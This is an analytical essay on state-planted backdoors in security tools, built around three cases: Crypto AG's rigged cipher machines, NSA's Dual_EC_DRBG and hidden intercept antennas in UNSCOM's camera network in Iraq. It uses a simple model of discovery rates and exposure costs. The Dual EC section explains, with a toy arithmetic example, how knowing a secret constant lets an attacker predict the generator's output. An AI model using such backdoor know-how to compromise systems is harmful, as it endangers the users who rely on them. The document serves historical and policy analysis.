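To prove that a supplier planted a backdoor, a recipient must show that the tool has a weakness, that someone put it there deliberately, and who did it. In 1976, Crypto's customers Italy and Egypt could show only the weakness. In 1994, Bühler correctly identified the culprit, or one of them, but had too little evidence to convince the police, who examined the machines and found nothing wrong.

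The documents published in 2020 described the rigging as a deliberate policy and named the agencies and officers who carried it out, so the discovery is best dated to that year.

Some experts would date the exposure earlier. Schneier wrote in 2020 that the story was not really news, because people in his field had long known that Crypto AG was rigging equipment for the Americans, and only the documents were new to him. He has a point, since anyone who took the press reports of the 1990s seriously had good reason to stop buying. But the company could still deny those reports, and Iran remained a customer even though it had as much cause for concern as any other.

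Suspicion does hurt the supplier. It lost access to the secrets of the half-dozen countries that left in the 1990s, and Crypto's reputation suffered. In the model from the previous section, suspicion lowers the yearly benefit B without triggering the full loss C. A supplier can tolerate that for a long time if enough customers stay.

### The routes to exposure

Technical analysis repeatedly revealed flaws, as the complaints of the 1970s show. Jürg Spörndli, an engineer at Crypto, found that he could break the HC-500 machines by comparing just 100 characters of scrambled text with the original message. But analyzing an algorithm reveals little about its designer's intentions. Outside experts can sometimes point to a suspicious design early on, as cryptographers did with the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, but they too may be unable to prove that the flaw was deliberate.

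Disaffected employees were better placed to explain why the flaws were there. The NSA understood the danger and opposed firing Frutiger in 1977, preferring to keep him quiet on the payroll. He and Bühler both talked to journalists after Crypto fired them. Their testimony spread suspicion widely, but the company could dismiss it as complaints from people with a grudge. The minutes of the 1975 meeting were stronger evidence because they named an NSA official.

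Careless public statements played a smaller part. Reagan's speech revealed that the United States could read Libyan messages, but not how. It alarmed Iran without proving anything about Crypto.

Several foreign intelligence services knew about the operation or its weak algorithms and could have exposed it at almost any time. From 1976 Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged details of the rigged algorithms in a secret alliance called Maximator. According to Crypto Museum, the Dutch navy showed Britain how to read Argentine messages during the Falklands War, after the NSA had refused to help. (The CIA history instead credits the Reagan administration with passing intelligence to Britain.) These services had little reason to warn the victims because they were reading the same messages, so each ally that learned the secret also gained an interest in keeping it.

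Conclusive proof came from documents. Friedman had left his papers to a library, where a journalist used them for a book published in 1982. Over the decades, the NSA removed sensitive letters from the collection, and CIA officers took incriminating papers from Hagelin's study. The CIA's own history of the operation, completed in 2004, eventually exposed it. The GPDel reports that the German side received a copy around 2005 and later added its comments, and that this version reached the media.

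The case of Omnisec, another Swiss company, shows that a recipient can sometimes find a backdoor by itself. Between 2002 and 2008, Swiss officials learned that Omnisec had sold insecure encryption equipment to the federal government and two large corporations, and took steps to fix the problem. The Swiss intelligence service knew about rigged algorithms, which could help it recognise weak equipment bought by Swiss customers. SRF publicly named Omnisec only in November 2020. A recipient that discovers a backdoor may prefer to fix it quietly, in which case nobody else learns of the discovery.

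### What the case implies about the discovery rate

Crypto also gives a rough figure for h, the yearly rate of discovery. The agencies bought the company in June 1970, and the media exposed it in February 2020, almost 50 years later. If the rate was constant, the best single estimate is one discovery in 50 years, or 2% a year.

The estimate depends on the dates chosen. Counting from Hagelin's understanding with Friedman in 1951 gives about 1.4%, and treating the television reports of March 1994 as the discovery gives just over 4%. All of these estimates are below the 6.7% needed to deter the supplier in the previous section's invented example.

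These estimates are also very uncertain because they rest on a single event. At a constant exposure rate of 7.4% a year, a backdoor would still have a 2.5% chance of lasting as long as Crypto's did. At a rate of only 0.05%, it would have a 2.5% chance of being exposed within that time. These rates are the limits of a standard 95% confidence interval, and the higher is nearly 150 times the lower. At a rate of 6.7%, about one backdoor in 27 would last as long as Crypto's, so the case does not rule out a rate high enough to deter states.

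To settle the matter, historians would need other cases rather than more precise dates. The known cases are not a random sample, and they leave out failures and operations that remain secret.

The rate of exposure probably also changed over time. It must have risen sharply after Bühler's arrest, and the agencies tried to lower it by supplying plausible replacements, paying for his release and denying everything. Their success depended on skill and luck that another supplier might not have. The longer a backdoor is kept secret, the more former employees and documents there are that could expose it.

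The 2% applies to the whole operation. For a typical customer, the yearly chance of obtaining proof by its own efforts was probably far lower. More than sixty governments had the chance, but the published accounts name no Crypto customer that succeeded. Each could also learn the truth from a leak, but the leak might come long after the damage.

The leak also came late. In the model, discovery ends the supplier's benefit, but by 2020 the CIA had already sold the company, having collected intelligence for as long as it found the operation worthwhile. Exposure could still damage the agency's reputation or harm it in other ways.

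### Why the BND left and the CIA stayed

After Bühler's arrest, the two owners saw the same evidence but disagreed about whether to continue. The BND agreed in 1993 to sell its half to the CIA for about $17 million and completed the sale in June 1994. The CIA continued for another 24 years, despite the television reports, the Baltimore Sun's articles and the cancelled contracts.

Fear of discovery was a major reason for the German decision, since exposure would now do more harm to the newly reunified Germany than before. According to the Post, BND officials worried that it would cause outrage in Europe and serious political and economic damage. The targets included Italy, Spain and Greece, Germany's partners in the European Union, and the Germans had long objected to American spying on allies.

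The benefit to the BND had also fallen. Crypto had once earned profits that the BND used to finance other operations, but by the early 1990s the company needed fresh money. Dobson and colleagues list the BND's lack of funds and Germany's changing role in Europe alongside the near-discovery in Iran. The CIA had a much larger budget and still wanted the intelligence, so the two partners could agree on h and still disagree about whether B exceeded hC.

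Germany wanted less exposure to the scandal, but it also wanted to keep reading the messages if it could. Crypto Museum reports that the terms of the sale entitled the BND to continued intelligence from the operation. The CIA claimed to have kept that promise, but BND sources said the Americans changed some algorithms so that Germany could no longer read the messages, and that Swedish intelligence had to help.

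Leaving also has a drawback that the original model omits, because a supplier that stops using a backdoor can still be caught for having planted it. Suppose the discovery rate has risen to 8% and the other numbers from the earlier example are unchanged (a yearly benefit of 10, a loss of 150 and a discount rate of 5%). Planting a new backdoor would now be worth (10 − 12)/0.13, or about −15, so a sensible supplier would not do it.

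For a supplier that has already planted a backdoor, leaving no longer has a value of zero. If leaving reduces the discovery rate only to 5%, and the loss from discovery stays at 150, leaving has a value of −7.5/0.10, or −75. Continuing is much better, even though starting would have been a mistake. Leaving becomes the better choice if other governments are far more forgiving of past spying. For example, if leaving cuts the loss from discovery to 20, its value is −1/0.10, or −10.

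The German choice makes sense under the second set of numbers. Being caught spying on fellow EU members would have been much worse than having to admit that an earlier government had done so. The documents that appeared in 2020 named the BND anyway, but for an operation it had left 26 years earlier.

The BND's exit is evidence that fear of discovery can influence a supplier, though the BND also had financial and political reasons to leave. It left only after 23 years of ownership and the arrest of a salesman. The risk of exposure had not stopped it from buying the company in 1970, when it already intended to rig the machines.

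## What a supplier loses when it is caught

The CIA had already sold off Crypto AG when the documents appeared in 2020, so it had no business left to lose. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, is a better test of what a supplier loses when it is caught. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a 2006 standard that companies in many countries built into security products. In 2013, leaked documents convinced most cryptographers that the NSA had put a backdoor in it. NIST had much to lose because it still wanted the world to use its standards.

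### Two constants and a secret number

Encryption keys must be unpredictable. Physical processes inside a computer produce random bits too slowly, so programs expand a short random number into a long stream that looks random. Anyone who can predict that stream can work out the keys and read the data they protect, however strong the encryption is.

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) does the stretching with points on an elliptic curve, which has a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives a new point, sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP.

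The standard publishes two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, and at each step it does two things:

1. It calculates sQ and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate as random bits.
2. It calculates sP and takes that point's horizontal coordinate as its next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points P and Q picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. An attacker who knows d and sees the output can reconstruct sQ and multiply it by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result contains the generator's next secret number, which lets the attacker calculate every later output.

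A small example of the trick uses whole numbers instead of points and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. If Q is 3 and d is 7, then P is 21. Starting from the secret number 5, the generator outputs 5 × 3 = 15 and moves on to 5 × 21 = 105, which leaves 4. The attacker sees 15, multiplies it by 7 and also gets 105, or 4, which gives the next output, 4 × 3 = 12. Anyone could find d here by dividing 21 by 3, but the equivalent calculation on a suitable elliptic curve would take too long to be feasible.

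The real generator leaves out 16 bits of each coordinate, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a page on a site where cryptographers collect research on the algorithm, 32 bytes of output are enough for the attack. Computers often send that much unencrypted, in the random values they exchange when setting up a secure connection.

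Dual EC's backdoor was designed more carefully than Crypto AG's. A capable analyst could break some of Crypto AG's rigged cipher machines without inside knowledge, but using Dual EC's backdoor requires a secret number, d. This requirement also protects the supplier from inspection, because an expert who reads the whole standard can prove that a backdoor is possible but cannot tell whether anyone knows d.

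### From warning to withdrawal

The NSA took Dual_EC_DRBG to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) before taking it to NIST. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, call this a clever move because academic cryptographers had little part in either body. ANSI charges high membership fees, and ISO admits only national standards bodies. By the time NIST considered the algorithm, some companies had already begun to implement the draft.

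NIST had four cryptographers and no specialist in elliptic curves, so it was poorly placed to resist the NSA. One of its researchers asked how P and Q had been generated and was told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. When concerns were raised about a backdoor, the NSA pointed out that users could choose their own points. It also said it needed NIST's approval for devices that already ran the algorithm. NIST approved Dual EC in 2006 as one of four generators, although it was several orders of magnitude slower than the others and researchers had found that its output was slightly biased.

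In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft engineers, explained the possible backdoor at a cryptography conference but did not accuse anyone of planting it. After Schneier publicized their warning in *Wired*, NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and that it did not plan to withdraw the algorithm.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, recounts this exchange in his contribution to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He thinks NIST could easily have dispelled the suspicion by choosing new points in a public ceremony, with a procedure anyone could check. The standard did let users substitute their own points, but it made the NSA's points the default and never explained why users might want to replace them.

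So the supplier lost almost nothing in the six years after the warning. On 5 September 2013, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described an effort to weaken commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment. On 21 April 2014, NIST (2014) announced that it had removed the algorithm from its draft revision, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It published the final version without the algorithm the following year.

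### What the documents prove

In the leaked documents, the NSA described its general aim of inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing the standards for them. Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*, a news summary, quotes a claim that the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard containing the Dual EC algorithm. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) note in *Dual EC* that the algorithm's designer could easily have chosen its elliptic-curve points so as to predict every output.

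The claim that the NSA chose them this way is an inference, because nobody has published d. The first newspaper reports gave details that pointed to the algorithm but did not name it. *The New York Times* identified it several days later. Experts differ in how confident they are. Kostyuk and Landau write that the NSA inserted the backdoor. Felten thought the cryptographers who believed there was a backdoor were "probably" correct, while Steve Lipner of Microsoft, another of the reviewers, wrote in 2014 that nobody had confirmed the allegations as far as he knew. Project Bullrun does not try to settle the question. NIST said it would never deliberately weaken a standard, but that denial does not cover the NSA.

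The inference is still strong. An innocent explanation would have to account for the NSA's insistence on a slow and biased generator and its silence about where the points came from. It would also have to account for a December 2013 Reuters report that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, RSA's toolkit for software developers.

Crypto AG's owners survived two decades of suspicion while there was no conclusive proof, but Dual EC lasted only days after the newspaper reports. One difference is that NIST did not have to defend the algorithm, because the same document included three other generators and most cryptographers thought the NSA had deceived NIST. Crypto AG could not have disowned its weak machines without giving up the operation. How soon discovery hurts a supplier therefore depends partly on whether its partners can drop the suspect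 tool without admitting guilt.

### A backdoor that someone else used

It is hard to say how much the NSA gained. In Scientific American's *NSA Efforts to Evade Encryption Technology Damaged U.S. Cryptography Standard*, Ari Juels, RSA's chief scientist, thought companies were unlikely to switch on Dual EC. Three months later, Reuters reported that RSA's toolkit used it by default. Researchers later found that an attacker could exploit Dual EC in several widely used encryption programs, with less computation than earlier studies had suggested. Other features of those programs sometimes hindered the attack.

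The American company Juniper used Dual EC in equipment that encrypts connections between offices, apparently because the US Defense Department wanted it. In 2021, Bloomberg reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had changed the algorithm's constants in Juniper's software in 2012. The hackers could install a point whose secret number they already knew, so they did not need to discover the NSA's. Kostyuk and Landau call this the worst that could happen, because an adversary could now read traffic that Americans thought was secure.

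The supplier's loss if a third party takes over the backdoor does not depend on discovery, so the earlier condition for planting one, B > hC, leaves it out. If k is the yearly chance of a takeover and L is the resulting harm to the supplier, the condition becomes B > hC + kL. In the invented example, with k = 3% and L = 100, the discovery rate needed for deterrence falls from 6.7% to (10 − 3)/150, or about 4.7%.

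A supplier risks most from a backdoor when its own side uses the tool. American companies and agencies relied on NIST's standards, so a flaw in them exposed Americans as well. A government that gave a rival a tool it did not use itself would run less of this risk. But a third country could still use the backdoor to break into the rival's weapons, which would be a loss for a supplier that wanted those weapons to be safe.

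### Losing trust and winning it back

Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, also took part in the 2014 review. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014), he thought the direct harm from the backdoor might be small because few people may have used the generator, but he called the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable". Other standards that the NSA had helped to develop now needed critical review, as did NIST's process for making new ones. Felten warned that NIST's credibility could not be rebuilt overnight.

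The suspicion spread to standards with no known flaw. In the late 1990s NIST had recommended fifteen elliptic curves that the NSA had generated from starting values of its own choosing. Felten explained that if the agency secretly knew that one curve in a million was weak, it could have tried about a million starting values until it produced a weak curve. He found no evidence that it had done so, and Kostyuk and Landau consider it extremely unlikely, partly because nobody has since found a weakness in the curves. Some cryptographers nevertheless began to doubt the curves, and standards groups considered replacements.

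NIST set about repairing the damage. According to Kostyuk and Landau, its main changes were these:

- It more than tripled its number of cryptographers by 2019 and invited guest researchers, some of them sponsored by foreign governments.
- It accepted contributions to proposed standards only in writing, which leaves a record of who suggested each change.
- It promised to name the NSA, or any other agency, as the designer whenever that agency helped to develop a standard.
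- It committed itself to open procedures, with public comment and, where suitable, competitions between rival algorithms.

Cryptographers distrusted NIST at first, but most of them went back to working with it. Leading experts from around the world attended its 2015 workshop on post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption that should withstand future quantum computers. When NIST then asked for algorithms, it received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who had sat on the review panel, told Kostyuk and Landau that NIST was "doing a good job". Daniel Bernstein, who suspected that the NSA still had a private channel to NIST, remained largely an outlier.

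Kostyuk and Landau conclude that NIST and the cryptographers were comfortable working together again by 2015. But they relied heavily on interviews with people who work with NIST, and Landau once sat on a federal board that advised it. Attendance and submissions are firmer evidence, though they measure participation more than trust. An anonymous cryptographer gave them a reason to take part other than trust, which is that an algorithm NIST chooses is used all over the world.

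Even so, the pessimism of 2014 and the optimism of 2022 are consistent. The reviewers described real damage soon after it occurred, and NIST repaired much of it by taking their advice. That quick repair weakens deterrence, since a supplier that expects its partners to return within a year or two has less to fear from discovery.

The NSA suffered a more lasting loss, because other countries no longer trusted its assurances. It later asked ISO to standardize two ciphers it had designed, Simon and Speck, but would not fully explain the reasoning behind them, and ISO turned them down. Russia's cipher Kuznyechik also dropped out of consideration at ISO after outside researchers doubted its designers' account of one component.

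### Why the users stayed

NIST also recovered because its users had no better alternative. Kostyuk and Landau examine the possible replacements and judge each one inadequate.

China and Russia have excellent cryptographers, but foreigners distrust their standards because both governments conduct surveillance without legal restraint. Israel's experts are among the best in the world, but other countries would fear a backdoor. An official Japanese committee recommends ciphers, but few people outside Japan have adopted its choices. Private companies lack NIST's official mandate, and their competitors would suspect them of favouring their own products.

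The European Union looked like the strongest candidate. Two Belgians designed the cipher that NIST adopted as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. But national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and European policymakers tend to treat cryptography as part of it. Senior European cryptographers said that Germany, France and Britain, then still a member, had opposed a joint effort on standards. The EU's cybersecurity agency spent its early years in Crete, far from the centres of policy and research.

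NIST also has an advantage that no rival can easily copy. US federal agencies often have to buy equipment that follows NIST standards, so manufacturers build those standards into their equipment and then sell the same equipment everywhere.

Users left more quickly where a good substitute existed. Bernstein had published an elliptic curve called Curve25519 years earlier, along with fast, working code. Google adopted it for secure web connections without consulting NIST, and Microsoft's product teams followed, passing over a proposal from their own researchers. NIST remained the organizer of large competitions but lost influence over a component that others could supply.

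Other governments have continued to develop their own standards since then. South Korea chose four post-quantum algorithms in January 2025, and the next month China's institute for commercial cryptography standards invited proposals for a new generation of algorithms. NIST's first three post-quantum standards, published in August 2024, remain the main reference for companies that sell internationally. The Snowden leaks cannot explain all of the movement away from NIST. China already had national ciphers before 2013, and a government that expects to be spied on has reason to want its own algorithms even if no one has been caught.

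### Lost sales

Analysts expected the leaks to cost American companies billions of dollars. In August 2013 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud computing companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. For the lower figure he assumed that they would eventually lose 10% of the foreign market, and for the higher one 20%. James Staten, an analyst at the research company Forrester, thought the damage could reach $180 billion. His estimate also included lost business from American customers who might avoid the cloud, and losses by foreign providers whose own governments also spied.

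These forecasts were calculated from assumed market shares within weeks of the first leaks. No collapse in sales followed. Amazon's cloud business, the largest of its kind, reported sales of $3.1 billion in 2013 and $12.2 billion in 2016. This does not prove the forecasts wrong, since Amazon might have grown faster without the leaks, but it shows that most customers were willing to keep buying.

China is the clearest case of lost business and the closest parallel to a rival being offered a safety tool. Reuters reported in February 2015 that the network equipment company Cisco had 60 products on a Chinese government purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. But Beijing also wanted to promote Chinese manufacturers, so fear of spying may have been as much an excuse as a reason for dropping Cisco.

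None of these figures isolates the cost of a backdoor. Snowden's documents also described the collection of telephone records and of data held by American internet companies, which probably worried foreign customers more than Dual EC, an obscure random number generator, did. Dual EC could account for only a small fraction of the lost sales.

The United States stood to lose much more. NIST estimated that AES had benefited the American economy by $250 billion. The agency had an interest in a high number, but even a tenth of it would be a lot to risk for one backdoor. The United States avoided a loss on that scale because the world kept using AES after 2013.

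### What a rival can take away

Several of these losses are smaller between rivals. A government that gives away a safety tool has no sales of it to the recipient to lose. Its companies might lose customers in third countries, but a rival that already restricts their products has little business left to withdraw.

Losing trust also matters less if the recipient never trusted the institution. China would not have been surprised to learn that the NSA spies on it. The damage is greater when the supplier works through a body that the rival does trust, such as an international inspectorate, because exposure then harms something many states use, as it did with the UN weapons inspections in Iraq. NIST was such a body, which is why Rivest thought the loss of its credibility was worse than the backdoor's direct effects.

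Retaliation by a rival could be mild or severe. In 2013 Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, put off a state visit to Washington over NSA spying, which hurt because the two countries were on good terms. Rivals have fewer friendly gestures to withdraw, and a government that runs its own spies may prefer to expel a few diplomats and move on. It might respond far more severely to a hidden switch in its weapons, since that threatens its ability to defend itself. Any estimate of how severely would be a guess, because none of the cases so far involves such a switch.

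The last loss is cooperation, which may be the largest for a supplier that wants its rival's weapons to be safe. The Dual EC case may be misleading here, because its users forgave NIST partly because they needed a common standard and had no other organization to run one. A rival that is offered a weapon lock does not need its locks to be compatible with the supplier's. It can decline the offer, or listen to the explanation and build its own lock, as Soviet engineers could after the Americans described theirs.

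In the invented example, a supplier is deterred only if the discovery rate is at least 20% a year when the recipient has no substitute and carries on as before. A rate of 6.7% is enough if the recipient can permanently stop using the supplier's tools. Because a rival can refuse the tools, fear of discovery protects it better than it protected NIST's users.

A rival is freest to reject a shared monitoring system before installing it. Once its forces depend on the system, removing it could leave them without protection for years, so the supplier may expect the rival to patch the system and keep using it. The rival can keep its threat of removal credible by maintaining its own alternative, but it would then have to pay for much of the work that the shared system was supposed to save.

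## Who decides and who pays

When the Dual EC backdoor came to light, NIST lost credibility for something the NSA had most likely done. The argument that fear of discovery deters backdoors assumes that the people who decide whether to plant one would also suffer the consequences if it were found. One test of that assumption is the monitoring system that the United Nations ran in Iraq in the 1990s. It is the closest known case to a backdoor in a shared safety tool, although the system was meant to stop Iraq from rebuilding forbidden weapons rather than to prevent accidents.

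After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check Iraq's declarations, oversee the destruction of the weapons and then monitor the factories and laboratories that could make more. The IAEA did the same for the nuclear programme. The Council barred other countries from buying Iraqi oil until Iraq complied.

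UNSCOM depended on governments for nearly everything. Its spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, said in his *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001) that governments supplied and paid the professional staff, while UN funds covered only support staff such as accountants and secretaries. The United States provided laboratory equipment, Britain provided computers, and Germany provided helicopter support. UNSCOM therefore had to trust both the people and the equipment that governments supplied.

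### Cameras and hidden antennas

In May 1993 UNSCOM began putting video cameras in Iraqi plants, and the network grew to cover more than 300 arms installations and research facilities. The cameras recorded onto magnetic tape, along with a log of each site's electricity use, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM started sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio. Relay stations boosted the signal, so inspectors could watch a distant factory almost live.

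American technicians built and maintained the relay stations. Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post on 2 March 1999 that the technicians were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the structures to intercept Iraqi military communications. Iraqi commanders reached their infantry and armoured units over microwave links, which send a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next. Aircraft and satellites have difficulty picking up such a beam, but a ground antenna near a main junction of the military network could intercept it. The technicians placed some of the relay stations near these junctions.

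This was a collection backdoor, because the cameras kept working. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and gained nothing from the intercepts. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in an Iraqi army corps's troop rotations. The system's main designer worked for US military intelligence, and at least two of the other technicians came from the CIA's clandestine service. The designer's team made repeated "maintenance" trips between September 1995 and June 1996, and told UNSCOM so little about them that its director of operations, US Air Force colonel James Moore, clashed with the designer several times. Washington eventually recalled Moore.

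The hidden antennas were separate from an operation code-named Shake the Tree, in which commercial scanners picked up the short-range radios that Iraqi security forces used while hiding weapons from inspectors. UNSCOM's leaders knew about Shake the Tree. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that UNSCOM had not agreed to the antennas and that the traffic they collected had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task. An American official told Gellman that the United States had a separate channel because it did not want its access to Iraqi communications to depend on a multinational body that might not last.

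### The risk that officials accepted

US officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting an international arms control system. They decided that the stakes in the conflict with Iraq were so high, and discovery so unlikely, that the risk was worth running.

The officials' reasoning follows the earlier test of whether the yearly benefit B exceeds hC. They thought that B was very large and h very low, though they did not claim that the loss would be small. If h is low enough, B can exceed hC even when C is disastrous. The officials gave no figures, so nobody outside can check the calculation. Gellman does not identify them or report that they asked anyone responsible for arms control how much damage exposure would do.

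The officials' estimate of h looks too low in hindsight. The relay stations went into service in March 1996, and the story came out three years later. The method used for the Crypto AG case gives a best estimate of 33% a year from one exposure in three years. The 95% confidence interval is again very wide, from under 1% a year to over 100%, so the officials may have judged the odds correctly and been unlucky.

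They may at least have been right about the Iraqis, since Gellman does not report that Iraqi technicians ever found the antennas. He relied on American government employees and documents describing the operation, so the secret came out on the supplier's side. A supplier that considers only whether the recipient's engineers can find a backdoor will underestimate h.

There were warnings before then. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff detected short radio bursts from the ground whenever an American U-2 spy plane flew over, but could not find the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and reported to Tehran that the Americans might be running an eavesdropping operation from the UN headquarters there. British intelligence intercepted his message. In May 1997 Britain's eavesdropping agency, GCHQ, asked the NSA for an explanation, and Gellman's sources say the NSA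 did not give one.

By the middle of 1997, two foreign governments had reason to suspect the operation, and one of them was hostile to the United States. Neither had convincing evidence, but a supplier that had approved the backdoor because discovery was unlikely should have reassessed the risk. Gellman mentions no reassessment. He reports that the Americans had abandoned the eavesdropping system by the time UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, but doesn't say why. If the NSA kept the British question to itself, the officials who had accepted the risk would have kept relying on an outdated estimate.

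### What exposure cost, and whom

News reports of spying through UNSCOM could not have caused Iraq to end inspections, because they appeared after the inspectors had left. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* records that Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes. The first newspaper stories about the spying appeared on 6 January 1999, and the report on the antennas followed in March. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of espionage, however, so suspicion may have contributed to the bans.

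Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA until 1997, gave another explanation for Iraq's refusal in Intellect Interviews' *The Search for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023). He said that UNSCOM's inspectors had behaved aggressively and sometimes humiliated the Iraqis, and that Iraq never stopped the IAEA's more courteous inspectors. But according to Arms Control Today's account from early 1999, Iraq banned both. UNSCOM's conduct may still have contributed to the refusal, but the comparison with the IAEA does not show that it did.

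Exposure affected what happened next. By early 1999 Iraq was refusing to let UNSCOM back, and Russia wanted to abolish it. According to Arms Control Today, even the January stories might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. UNSCOM's Australian chairman, Richard Butler, announced in February that he would not seek another term, though he had been under attack in the Security Council before any of the stories appeared. When he heard about the antennas, he told associates that if the allegations were true, he and his predecessor Rolf Ekeus had been "played for suckers". He had spent most of his career on arms control and thought such spying helped only its opponents.

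On 27 March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, and that monitoring serve only the purposes the Security Council had set. Springer links both recommendations to the spying reports. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Blix took charge in March 2000, after the Council had failed to approve Ekeus. The Council gave itself a much larger role in running UNMOVIC, according to the Washington Institute, and UNMOVIC was less independent than UNSCOM.

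Blix told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that when the story broke "the whole of UNSCOM was discredited", and that this was one reason the Council wanted a new agency. He was recalling events from a decade earlier and placed the scandal about a year too late. He was also describing UNSCOM's general closeness to American and British intelligence, including inspectors who worked for both, not the antennas in particular. Still, few people were better placed to know the scandal's effects, because he had to work with the consequences.

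The Council had other reasons to start again, including its own divisions over sanctions. Ekeus told the Iraq Inquiry that the Council had dissolved arguably the most successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament, and that the British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, had forced this through "in spite of American doubts and hesitations". If he was right, the United States lost an inspection body it would have preferred to keep.

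Neither UNSCOM nor its successor had inspectors in Iraq from December 1998 until November 2002. Blix told Arms Control Today (*Anticipating Inspections*) that his teams would first have to establish new baselines because no one had monitored the sites since UNSCOM left. He credited the American military build-up with persuading Iraq to readmit inspectors. Iraq was still using the old spying scandal in September 2002, when its ambassador to the UN circulated a letter that cited an interview with Ekeus as proof that Washington had planted spies in UNSCOM (reproduced in Aldouri 2002, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*).

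Blix also had to deal with Saddam Hussein's fear that inspectors would give foreign intelligence services a list of targets to bomb. Powell (2004), in *Seeking the Truth*, calls the fear valid and describes Blix's efforts to reassure the Iraqis that intelligence agencies would give his inspectors tips and get nothing back. Blix had to overcome the distrust even though he had neither planted nor approved the antennas.

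The intelligence services lost much less. They had already abandoned the antennas, and they kept what they had learned about the Iraqi army in three years. *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999) quotes a retired CIA officer who regretted the wider loss and hoped the intelligence had been "worth losing the only access" that disarmament experts had to Iraq. The article appeared a week before Gellman's report and dealt with earlier stories of spying through UNSCOM.

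### How solid the story is

Ekeus, who chaired UNSCOM when the relay stations went up, did not believe the antennas existed. He told Gellman that the stations stood in the open under Iraqi control and that Iraqi counterintelligence was "dismantling these stations all the time", so its technicians would have noticed any part that did not belong. Scott Ritter, a former chief inspector, insisted that American spies could not have worked under UNSCOM's cover without his knowledge. In Vest and Madsen's article, veterans of such operations replied that he was the sort of person nobody would have told.

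Ekeus's objection is harder to dismiss, because he is right that the Iraqis had every opportunity. But it depends on an Iraqi technician being able to tell an antenna that sent video from one that intercepted other signals, on a tower built to carry antennas. In July 2002 Ekeus accused the United States of exploiting the inspections to learn about Iraq's security services and conventional forces. The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors* reported that he was unclear about which incidents had taken place while he was in charge, so his accusation does not amount to a retraction.

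The American government's reaction gives the story some support. In January 1999 a senior official had told reporters that the United States did not put people on UN teams to act as its agents. After Gellman's questions, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat a categorical denial. A White House spokesman told CBS News that everything the United States had done was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been left uninformed (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). Gellman's account is probably accurate, though it rests on unnamed sources rather than physical evidence such as a captured antenna.

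A more serious limitation is that Iraq had no real choice about the cameras. It accepted them under threat of sanctions and force, so the United States had almost no voluntary cooperation with it to lose. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, played down the wider harm by arguing that Iraq was a unique case and UNSCOM need not be treated as a precedent, because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. But Butler, Ekeus and Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, feared that the allegations would make future agreements harder to verify. A state that joins an arrangement voluntarily can also leave it, so a supplier caught spying on a willing recipient would have more to lose than the United States had in Iraq.

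### The split between those who gain and those who pay

An intelligence service that plants a backdoor gets the information. If the backdoor is discovered, diplomats must rebuild relations, agencies that work on safety or arms control find that nobody trusts their tools, and later governments inherit the distrust. Economists call harm that falls on someone other than the decision-maker a negative externality.

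The model can show how much this matters. In the invented example, the backdoor brings 10 units a year and discovery costs 150. If the people deciding count only part of that loss, they need a much higher discovery rate to deter them:

| Share of the loss that the deciders count | Loss they count | Discovery rate needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 6.7% a year |
| Two-thirds | 100 | 10% a year |
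| One-third | 50 | 20% a year |
| One-tenth | 15 | 67% a year |

Suppose the true rate of discovery is 10% a year. The country as a whole should then expect to lose 15 units a year and gain 10. A service that counts only a third of the loss expects to lose 5 and gain 10, so it goes ahead, which is rational by its own accounting.

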